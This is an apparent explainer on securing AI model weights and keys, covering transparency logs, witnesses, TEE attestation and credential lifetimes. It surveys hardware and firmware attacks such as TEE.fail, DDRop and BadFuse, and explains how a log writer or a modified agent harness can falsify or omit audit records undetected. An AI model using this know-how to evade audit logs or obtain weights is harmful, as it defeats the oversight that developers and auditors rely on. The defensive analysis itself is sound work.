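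But the administrator can recalculate the later hashes, which takes a laptop seconds even for a million entries. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposed control layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, therefore lets a checker compare the log with a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. In its current release, one administrator controls both the log and the checker, so the checker would miss a rewrite by that administrator.

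A chain is also slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor has to see every entry from that one to the end and recalculate their hashes, about half a million on average.

### A four-entry Merkle tree

Certificate authorities may soon use Merkle trees for batches of certificates, and these trees also solve this problem for logs. For example, suppose a toy hash function combines a left-hand number *x* and a right-hand number *y* into (3*x* + 5*y*) mod 97, and the hashes of four log entries are 12, 40, 7 and 55.

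| Part of the tree | Calculation | Result mod 97 |
|---|---|---:|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 5 × 40 = 236 | 42 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 7 + 5 × 55 = 296 | 5 |
| Tree head | 3 × 42 + 5 × 5 = 151 | 54 |

The log's operator signs the tree head, 54. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor an inclusion proof of two numbers, 55 and 42. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get 7, combines 7 with 55 to get 5, then combines 42 with 5 to get 54, which matches the signed tree head. The auditor does this without seeing the other three entries. If someone had altered entry 3 so that its hash was 8, the same steps would give 69 instead of 54.

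A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log. When the log had three entries, its head was 3 × 42 + 5 × 7 = 161, or 64 mod 97. An auditor who kept that head receives 42, 7 and 55. The auditor computes the old head, 64, from the first two numbers and the new head, 54, from all three. The new tree therefore contains the old entries unchanged.

It would be easy to find false entries that fit this toy formula, so real logs use SHA-256. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof, so proving that a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) contains a given entry takes about 20 hashes, the same number as for a certificate in a batch of that size.

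An inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest one about a key. If the log names Alice as custodian in March and Bob in June, the proof for Alice's entry will still verify in December. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes this limit in a service he built for looking up people's encryption keys. An auditor who wants to know the current custodian has to read the whole log or trust an index.

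### Split histories and outside witnesses

An administrator who controls the log and its signing key can write two histories. Suppose the administrator shows the security team a log whose fourth entry, with hash 55, records that someone exported the key, but shows the company's auditors a version in which the fourth entry is a routine test with hash 20. The second version has the head 52. Both heads have valid signatures and are consistent with the earlier head of 64. Neither group can find anything wrong until they compare heads. Two different signed heads for a log of the same length then prove that somebody cheated.

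Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an outside service that stores the latest head it has seen from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new head and a consistency proof. The witness signs the head only if the proof is valid, so a witness that has signed 54 will not sign 52. Auditors accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed. Valsorda's service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which adds less than a second to key registration.

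If auditors require *q* signatures from *n* witnesses, any two sets of signers share at least 2*q* − *n* members, who would all have to sign both histories. A split therefore needs only one dishonest witness under a two-of-three rule and three under a four-of-five rule, though the four-of-five log stops if two witnesses are offline. Under a three-of-ten rule, two sets of signers need not overlap. Valsorda's remedy in that case is to show signatures from at least eight of the ten to the people checking the log.

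The operator's own witness should not count as an independent check. Valsorda's company, Geomys, runs both the key service and one of its three witnesses. A dishonest Geomys could have its witness sign two different histories, then send one to each of the other two witnesses, which would sign without seeing the other history. One of those two is a test service run by a Google team, and Transparency.dev warns that nobody should rely on it. This setup is acceptable for a demonstration, but an AI developer protecting a root key would need several independent witnesses.

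There are few witnesses to choose from. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians, but counts the Google team that operates them as a single reputation. The witnesses' signatures also need to remain secure as elliptic-curve cryptography weakens. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a post-quantum ML-DSA key for its test witness alongside an older Ed25519 one.

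Witnesses need to see a log's heads and proofs but not its entries, so an AI developer could have outsiders witness a custody log without revealing who holds its keys. But those outsiders couldn't notice a suspicious entry, because they couldn't read it.

### Certificate Transparency and Sigstore

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes the largest working example, a system designed to let anyone audit certificate authorities. An authority submits each website certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't order. The IETF's later standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, acknowledges that a dishonest log operator could get around its checks by showing different people different versions of the log.

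These logs are nearly complete for certificates used with browsers, but not for those used only with curl, Python and other programs that don't check whether a certificate was logged. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft, would require each certificate to include proof that it was logged, so an authority could not issue a usable certificate without logging it.

Sigstore applies the idea to software. According to *Sentry* (2025), which extends the method to models and datasets, a publisher logs in with an existing account, hashes the file and signs the hash. A public log called Rekor records the signature and the identity behind it. If a thief takes over the account, Rekor will list the thief's release under the victim's name, but the victim can look for entries they didn't make. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* documents a tool that uses the log by default. The log's software added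 support for witnesses in version 2.0.1, a month after version 2.0.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases* page.

### The limits of a perfect log

A well-witnessed log proves that an entry existed by the time the witnesses signed a log head covering it, and that nobody has altered the entry since. The entry's own timestamp is weaker evidence, because the writer could have backdated it.

A log can't prove that it is complete. Suppose a developer claims that two people approved every use of a wrapping key in March, and offers a signed and witnessed log as evidence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the log can't establish such a claim if the developer wrote all the records. If staff used the key 40 times with two approvals each time, the log would be identical whether or not they also used it once without approval and left that use out. An auditor following any fixed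 rule must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and accepting the claim would be wrong if the unlogged use occurred. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't help, because an unlogged event doesn't change any of them.

Disproving the claim is easier. One authenticated use is enough, provided that an independent and complete list of approvals has none to match it.

Designers of such logs generally accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes that people record events honestly. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company could leave events out of their system, and they rely on contracts to deter this.

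Records can be missing from a ledger even if no one was dishonest. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports measurements in which two programs writing to the same ledger at once silently lost 9.66 percent of the records, and eight programs lost 31.32 percent.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the writer of a log falsifies it. They modified a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and records its actions. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added an invented sentence. The harness's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. In a separate test of careful reading, with 115 altered records, a panel of people detected only 37 percent of the alterations and a leading AI model detected 49 percent.

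A log also can't prove that the named person was at the keyboard. In one of Zhao's examples, an email goes out after a confirmation under a user's account. The record proves only that the software logged a confirmation for that account. Zhao's proofs assume that an approval from a signed-in account comes from its holder, which is false if a thief is using a stolen session. For a key, door logs and video can narrow down who was present, as they do at IANA's key ceremonies.

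A log cannot prove that no copy of the key exists, because a thief can read the key from memory without using any of the functions that write to the log. Attestation makes a copy less likely but can't rule out a flaw in the hardware security module (HSM). Even when a theft is known, records may not show how it happened. Microsoft, for example, could not establish how intruders obtained a signing key that they used in 2023.

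### A second writer

The completeness problem is manageable if someone the log writer doesn't control keeps a second record. Dai and colleagues placed a ledger outside the harness, at the points where it had to call the model or act on its surroundings, and looked for entries that appeared in only one record. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

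For a signing key, an auditor can compare the HSM's signature counter with the token service's log. If the counter has risen by 1,204 in a month and the log lists 1,203 tokens, one signature is unaccounted for. The comparison proves little if the same administrator can reset the counter and edit the log. It also misses signatures made with a stolen copy of the key. The services that receive tokens could catch those by reporting any token missing from the log.

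A service can also refuse to act until it has saved a record. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on a service that decides whether an AI agent may take each action. The service adds its decision to a hash chain and waits for the database to save it to disk before answering. Over 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 13 ways. Across 155,946 requests, every answer that reached a client was in the chain. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still passed verification.

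With the safer order, an entry doesn't prove that the approved action took place. The chain recorded decisions for 287 requests that never received an answer.

Saving the record took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision under light load. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99 percent of requests within half a second. That is about 210,000 an hour, which is plenty for a service that issues tokens to a developer's staff but too few for a large public API that logged every request in one chain. Separate chains would help, since four together handled about three times as much at full load.

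### Records for model weights

A developer can sign a checkpoint much as they would a software release. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, the publisher hashes each file in the model's directory and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who loads the model can recalculate the hashes and detect a changed or missing file. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA already signs the models in its public catalogue this way, but that checking the signatures during download is still a manual step.

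The check takes time because the computer has to read the whole file. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that verifies model files before loading them, took 3.3 seconds to verify one gibibyte. At that speed a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes, although a server could check many files in parallel. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes calculating the hashes on the graphics processors that will run the model. It also points out that each conversion of a model, such as compressing its weights, requires a new hash and signature.

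Signing a checkpoint protects against substitution but not theft, because a stolen copy passes the same check as the original. The signature also can't show whether someone planted a hidden behaviour before the developer signed.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, go further. They propose that developers regularly compare the weights in use with reference hashes, and record who approved each deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. They also suggest saving a snapshot at each training step, so that an investigator could find when someone tampered with a model, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. If each snapshot took one terabyte, 100,000 steps would fill 100,000 terabytes. Keeping only a 32-byte hash of each would take 3.2 megabytes. The hashes would let the developer authenticate any snapshots it kept, but not recreate the ones it deleted.

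Signed checkpoints identify weights but don't show where the copies are. To track the copies, a developer needs a manifest that lists each one's checkpoint hash, location, custodian, encryption key, creation date and deletion date. Regular storage searches can reveal unlisted copies, but only on systems the developer can search.

Logs of who decrypted which weights are easier to produce, since cloud key services already record requests to decrypt a data key. If each copy of the weights has its own data key, these records show which account requested access to which copy. The developer can compare them with its approvals and with logs from the machines that load the weights.

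Researchers have also built prototypes that record each use of a model. *Cascadia* (Parij, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running models across office computers. The machine that receives a request and the one that answers it each add the exchange to their own hash chain. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, use protected hardware to sign a record of each request passing through a gateway to an outside model provider. In their tests, this added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. The gateway's operator can still withhold a record. The customer waiting for it would notice, but an auditor who sees only the stored records would not.

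Once a machine holds a data key, it can decrypt the same weights again without sending the key service another request to log, so none of these records covers that repeated use.

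## How are model weights released only to approved machines?

A key service can check the requesting account and the approvals behind the request before it gives out a data key, but neither check shows what software is running on the machine that will receive the key. An intruder who has altered that machine's operating system can wait for a researcher to load a checkpoint, then copy the decrypted weights from memory. A developer can make this harder by keeping the weights encrypted until the machine proves what it is running. It does this with an attestation like the ones an HSM signs about its keys, except that this one describes the machine's software.

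### Trusted execution environments and measured boot

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all the other software on it, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). In cloud data centres, the protected part is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the hypervisor from reading or changing it. NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, have a similar mode.

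Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the aim of secure enclaves as separating the cloud provider that runs the chip from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer that controls the data. The separation is incomplete because, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, the customer still has to trust AMD's factories, firmware and root keys, and has to trust whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. The server is usually housed by the cloud company whose hypervisor the customer has decided not to trust.

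A machine can attest to its software only if it recorded that software while starting up. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a hash chain, like the one for custody records. A register that software cannot overwrite holds the chain's latest value.

The toy hash used earlier for Merkle trees, (3*x* + 5*y*) mod 97, can illustrate the effect. Here *x* is the register's old value, *y* is the next program's hash, and the register starts at 0. Three programs with hashes 12, 40 and 7 take the register to 60, then 89, then 11. If an intruder alters the second program so that its hash is 41, the register ends at 26 instead of 11. The altered program can't prevent this change, because the first program recorded its hash before starting it. With SHA-256, it also couldn't find extra entries that bring the register back to the expected value.

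Measured boot only keeps a record. A separate safeguard, secure boot, blocks programs that lack an approved signature. Both depend on a first program that nothing else checks, so manufacturers build it permanently into the chip.

The record also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a system for checking Linux computers, can't detect code injected into a program that is already running. A correct measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved weight loader with a bug that copies weights into a log file would still produce a valid attestation.

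### From a random challenge to a data key

When a machine asks for the data key to a checkpoint, the exchange has seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenge | The key service sends a fresh random number | Replaying an old report |
| 2. Signed reports | The TEE creates a key pair; the processor signs the challenge, the measurements and the new public key; each accelerator signs its own measurements | Altered software that lies about itself |
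| 3. Certificates | The service checks the signatures back to the manufacturers' root keys | A fake processor simulated in software |
| 4. Revocation and version | The service looks for revoked certificates and outdated firmware | Chips with known stolen keys or known flaws |
| 5. Approved list | The service compares the measurements with its list and checks that debugging is off | Genuine hardware running the wrong program |
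| 6. Release | The service encrypts the data key to the TEE's new public key | Interception and relaying |
| 7. Clearing | The TEE erases the key and weights when the job ends | The machine's next user reading what is left |

Suppose an intruder saves a report that an approved machine produced on Monday, then uses a flaw to steal the TEE's private key from its memory. Without step 1, the intruder could send Monday's report on Friday and decrypt the reply, even if the machine had since been wiped. A fresh challenge makes the old report useless. Challenges must be long enough that they are very unlikely to repeat. The chance that any two of a billion 128-bit challenges match is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, by a bound that Wang and Tian use for random identifiers in their gateway.

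An intruder can also relay the service's challenge to an approved machine and return that machine's genuine report, so steps 1 to 5 all succeed. But the report contains the approved machine's public key, so the intruder receives a data key that only that machine can decrypt.

The service must also confirm that the accelerators are attached to the processor that signed the main report. Otherwise, an attacker can pair their own machine with somebody else's accelerator report. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail*, using an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer.

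The approved list needs as much protection as the data key, since anyone who can add a program to it can have the weights released to that program. In Wang and Tian's design, the gateway's operator can announce new software versions, but each client keeps its own list, which the operator can't extend. An AI developer could require dual authorization for every addition. It should also remove old versions promptly, because an intruder may choose to run an approved loader with a known bug.

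The key service can't check the last step in advance. It relies on the approved program and the hardware to erase the memory properly.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The preliminary SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 builds a network around this kind of check. Its central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated network within a single building that contains every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all take place there. The enclave has no internet connection, and a physical limit on outgoing data slows any attempt to copy the weights out.

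The draft allows only tested and signed code to run inside the enclave. It bans interactive coding there, which would be a large change for researchers who are used to typing a command and looking at the result. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves would take place in confined machines outside the enclave, where they could query a model without reading its weights.

The draft's identification and authentication controls apply to accelerators as well as people. Each accelerator would sign its boot measurements with an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Accelerators working together would authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host computer. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting them.

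The draft's integrity controls require the accelerator to verify its own boot process, accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and check a signature on every program it runs, including the small routines that multiply matrices. The draft also treats poisoned training data and similar inputs as malicious code, since data can misdirect a correctly signed program.

Even if the developer signs each routine separately, a compromised host could combine them to steal weights. Suppose one approved routine copies numbers between areas of memory and another sends results to the host. The host could call the first to copy weights into the results area, then call the second to send them out. The draft calls this a composition attack and suggests two possible defences. The firmware could accept routines only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or the developer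 could merge many routines into one large program and approve that as a unit. The draft leaves open whether either defence is practical for everyday training and research.

Current hardware does not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the computer's main processor. An attacker who defeats the processor's TEE can therefore undermine the accelerator's protection. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, whereas the draft calls for tamper protection wherever weights are unencrypted, including the accelerator's computing cores and memory. New security features take years to reach a chip, so a developer hoping to meet the draft's target of 2028 or 2029 would have to persuade manufacturers now to add them.

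### Cheap attacks on the memory bus

Data is exposed to physical attack when it leaves the processor for the memory chips, as *YAVIN* (2026) explains. In 2025, university researchers carried out such attacks cheaply using interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

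TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5 in October 2025. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an Intel-certified attestation key from an Intel server with fully updated software, which let them sign reports for protected environments that did not exist. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes, and one forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest servers.

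*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier system for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version gave up that variation to protect up to a terabyte.

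Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats the company's position that physical attacks like this one are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it couldn't fix existing processors with an update because the encryption is built into the hardware.

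In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor attack using an interposer that is built from $159 of parts and can be installed in minutes. The interposer drops chosen writes to memory, leaving the old data in place. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor accepts it as current because server TEEs don't check whether memory is up to date. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to alter protected data on a fully updated TDX system rather than only read it.

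DDRop lets an attacker pass attestation without stealing an attestation key. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing a program that copies weights, then replaces the machine's recorded measurement with that of an approved loader. The processor signs the false measurement with its genuine key. In the seven-step exchange, the challenge would be fresh, the certificates valid and the measurement on the approved list, so the service would encrypt the data key to the attacker's program. Intel's stronger memory-protection mode prevents some of DDRop's other effects but not this one.

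The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a developer that owns its servers and guards the building. The TEE then protects against a hacked operating system, which is a much more common problem than physical tampering. The position is less reassuring for a developer that rents its servers. KU Leuven (2025) said maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes could provide physical access to a server, and De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery. State intelligence services, the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, can use all of these routes.

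### Attacks through software alone

A malicious cloud company, or an intruder who has taken over its servers, may not need an interposer. Researchers disclosed several software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP during 2026. These attacks count as flaws under AMD's threat model, which assumes a hostile hypervisor.

CISPA, a German research institute, announced StackWarp in January. In April, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware says works every time. *Mior* (2026), from the same project, misdirects the security processor's memory traffic during startup, so the chip's memory protections never take effect. *SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave in the processor's cache. Under AMD's schedule, server makers were to receive the main firmware for Skyfall in November 2026 and for Mior in December, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page.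 Customers then have to wait for their server maker's update.

Firmware updates can restore trust because AMD gives each firmware version a different attestation key. The processor starts with a secret root seed and hashes it 255 − *n* times to get the seed for version *n*. Version 10 gets a seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets one hashed 244 times. Someone who breaks into version 10 can hash its seed again to get version 9's, but would have to reverse the hash to get version 11's. A key service that accepts only version 11 is therefore safe from keys stolen through version 10.

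In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) got around this on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They exploited an old firmware flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then extracted the root seed in an attack they call BadFuse. An attacker with the root seed can compute the key for every firmware version, including future ones, so no firmware update can make that chip trustworthy again.

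AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. This is unconvincing because AMD introduced version-specific keys to prevent an attacker who exploits old firmware from posing as new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that the keys don't prevent this on Milan.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturer's response |
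|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical; under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from AMD virtual machines | Out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Ability to run code inside AMD virtual machines | Microcode update |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host's software | Reading and changing AMD memory; forged reports | Firmware update |
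| BadFuse, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Root seed for all of a Milan chip's attestation keys | No action thought necessary |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Host software and a brief visit; $159 | False measurements in genuine Intel reports | Intel and AMD had advance notice |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Reading and changing AMD memory; forged reports | Firmware for server makers due in December |
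| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Data from AMD virtual machines | Microcode; firmware for server makers due in November |

These are all laboratory demonstrations, but they matter to a developer deciding how much to rely on a rented TEE, particularly because several teams have published their code.

### Why one attestation key affects every verifier

A key service checks processors remotely, so someone who extracts a processor's attestation key can answer the service's challenges from an ordinary laptop and put his own public key in the forged report. Any service that accepts all genuine processors from the same manufacturer will accept the forgery, regardless of who owns the service or where the original chip was.

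A service that releases model weights to approved machines is only as safe as the least secure chip it trusts. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million processors, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of having its key exposed. The chance that at least one key has been exposed is about 63 percent. If a developer accepts only its own 10,000 processors, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The 63 percent figure is optimistic, because an attacker can also buy a server and work on it at home.

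Revoking the stolen key's certificate would stop the forgeries, but a chip keeps working normally after someone copies its key, so nobody knows which key was stolen and the certificate stays valid.

Chuang and colleagues also used the Intel key they had stolen to pass NVIDIA's accelerator attestation while running AI workloads without any TEE protection.

They recommend accepting only listed processors in buildings known to be secure, or at least checking that a machine belongs to a trusted cloud. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's evidence. AMD already lets cloud providers load their own attestation keys, which tie a report to the provider. For an AI developer, a list of individual chips is stronger, because a thief would need the key from one of the developer's own servers. The list doesn't help against Mior if the malicious host is the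 company that runs those servers.

A forged attestation report also gets a thief past only one of the chain's checks, and the thief still needs the encrypted weights, a connection to the key service and credentials it accepts. Operators should keep the service's other checks as strict as they would be without attestation.

### What outsiders can verify

The best-known deployed systems of this kind protect users' data from the company running the model, rather than protecting the weights from thieves. The user's device takes the place of the key service and releases the user's request instead of a data key.

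Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public, append-only log. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, released source code for some components, and gave researchers a way to run the software on their own Macs. Outsiders can therefore check the software for hidden ways of storing requests. They can't independently confirm the hardware's part of the attestation, because Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers, three roles that a TEE is supposed to separate. Apple inspects the servers before use while an outside observer monitors the process, but users have to trust the result.

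Meta's Private Processing, announced for WhatsApp in 2025, uses AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators, so its attestations depend on keys that Meta doesn't control. This makes them better evidence if Meta itself is dishonest. However, Meta does control the host software, and that control is all that Fabricked or Mior requires on a server without the fixes. Google's Private AI Compute, also from 2025, uses Google's own accelerators, and outsiders rely largely on a review by the security firm NCC Group.

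Published designs for protecting weights describe how a good system would work, but they don't let outsiders check which machines can obtain a developer's weights today or who can change the approved list. In 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators with unique cryptographic identities, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described how a small trusted program could decrypt prompts and weights only inside a protected environment.

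A developer could let an auditor send fresh challenges to every server in its inventory and compare the signed reports with the approved list. This would check those servers, but it would not detect a machine missing from the inventory that already held a decrypted copy of the weights.

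## How do credential lifetimes limit misuse, and who enforces them?

Before a machine can receive a data key, it usually has to present a token or certificate that expires. The issuer chooses the expiry time and writes it into the credential, but each service that accepts the credential has to enforce it. An expired credential still has a valid signature, so a stolen copy stops working only if the service that receives it checks the expiry time against a reliable clock and refuses it.

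### What a service checks

| Check | What the service confirms | What can happen if it skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The issuer's public key verifies the token | Anyone can write a token with any name and expiry |
| Issuer | The token comes from the issuer responsible for this service | A poorly protected issuer, such as one for a test system, can grant access to real data |
| Audience | The token names this service as its recipient | Another service that receives the token can reuse it here |
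| Start time | The token's validity has begun | A token for next week's maintenance works today |
| Expiry | The token's validity has not ended | A token from an old log file works until the service stops trusting the signing key |
| Revocation | The issuer has not withdrawn the token | A withdrawn token works until it expires |

The service checks the token's signature first because an attacker could have edited the other fields. It may have to read the issuer's name before that to choose a public key, but it should choose from its own list of approved issuers and not follow an address in the token.

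*RFC 9068* (Bertocci), an internet standard for signed access tokens, requires services to check a token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, but not whether it has been revoked. Services must also reject tokens whose signing algorithm is given as "none". The standard sets no maximum lifetime, and its sample token lasts about 245 days. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US agencies and their cloud providers, recommends a limit of one hour. It also calls for an immediate security alert when a token's audience is wrong or missing.

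Computers' clocks differ slightly, so services usually accept a token for a short time after it expires. Bertocci's standard suggests no more than a few minutes. One widely used token library, whose source code Materialize publishes, defaults to 60 seconds. A programmer using that library can also turn the expiry check off, perhaps to get a test to pass, and forget to turn it back on. Normal use won't reveal the mistake because honest clients send fresh tokens. An auditor can find it by sending each service an expired but otherwise valid token, and can test the other checks in the same way.

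### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a token has a lifetime *L*, a thief steals it at age *a*, and services allow a clock tolerance *c*. Without revocation, the thief can use it for

*W* = *L* − *a* + *c*

For a 60-minute token stolen at minute 10, with five minutes' tolerance, *W* = 60 − 10 + 5 = 55 minutes.

If the developer can revoke the token, the limit becomes

*W* = min(*L* − *a* + *c*, *D* + *P*)

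where *D* is the time from the theft until the security team detects it and revokes the token, and *P* is the time until every service refuses it. The next table uses the same theft and tolerance, with *P* set at 15 minutes.

| Credential | Detected after 20 minutes | Detected after two days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60-minute token, no revocation | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 60-minute token, revocable | 35 minutes | 55 minutes |
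| 28-hour token, revocable | 35 minutes | 27 hours 55 minutes |
| API key without expiry, revocable | 35 minutes | 2 days 15 minutes |

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential can be used even if nobody detects the theft, whereas revocation helps only if someone detects it quickly. A developer who lengthens token lifetimes because revocation has become fast is therefore relying on quick detection.

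None of these limits applies to a thief who has the issuer's signing key, so the key's own lifetime matters instead. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing a signing key after at most 30 days if a cloud provider shares it among customers, three months if it serves one customer, and a year if an agency runs the system itself. Services must also stop trusting the old key. The key that intruders used against Microsoft's email service in 2023 had been due for retirement two years earlier.

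### From API keys to website certificates

| Credential | Usual lifetime | How the holder gets the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | No expiry unless someone sets one | A person replaces it |
| Access token | About an hour | The program presents a refresh token |
| Refresh token | Two weeks or more | The user logs in, or the issuer replaces it at each use |
| Workload certificate (SPIFFE) | One hour | Local software fetches it automatically |
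| Public TLS certificate | Up to 200 days | Renewal software proves control of the domain |

A refresh token is a credential that a program can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. Mohammad (2024), in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*, reports that refresh tokens in Microsoft's Entra ID last 14 days or more and access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes.

Credentials for programs used to last much longer. In Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of servers, standard service tokens once never expired, according to KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* gives a default lifetime of one hour for SPIFFE certificates. SPIFFE tokens last five minutes by default, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*. SPIFFE still recommends certificates wherever possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can replay it, whereas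 using a certificate also requires its private key, which never crosses the network.

The lifetimes of public website certificates are also getting shorter, but more slowly. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* gives the schedule: 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, stays a day under each limit and will move to 99 days on 1 March 2027.

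CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 certificate authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four voting browser makers supported it. The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue, and the domain may since have changed hands. By 2029, an authority will not be able to rely on proof of domain control that is more than ten days old. The ballot also argues that short lifetimes make it easier to abandon a weakened algorithm, and that argument looks stronger after the disclosures of December 2026.

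Neither these rules nor Chrome's P-256 deadline covers an AI developer's private certificates, so a forgotten internal server can have a ten-year certificate without breaking any industry rule.

### How renewal can undo a short lifetime

A thief who steals a refresh token along with a one-hour access token can get a new access token every hour. If the refresh token lasts 14 days, so does the thief's access, unless someone revokes the refresh token. The one-hour limit still helps when only the access token leaks, for example through a log file.

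IETF's *RFC 9700* describes a way to detect a stolen refresh token. Each time a program uses one, the issuer replaces it and records that the old one belonged to the same login. If a thief copies a researcher's refresh token and uses it first, the thief receives the replacement, and the researcher's program later presents the old token. The issuer can't tell which request came from the thief, so it revokes the current refresh token and makes the researcher log in again.

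This works only if both the researcher and the thief use the token. If the researcher closes her laptop on Friday evening and the thief starts refreshing an hour later, the issuer has nothing to compare the thief's requests with until she returns on Monday. The thief could collect about 60 one-hour access tokens in the meantime. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that a person's refresh token last no longer than the maximum time allowed between that person's logins.

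Automated renewal creates the same problem for programs. SPIRE, SPIFFE's reference software, checks a program's attributes and surroundings before issuing its next certificate. An intruder who has copied one certificate and its key loses access within the hour. But an intruder running code inside the approved program gets each new certificate too, because the program still passes the checks.

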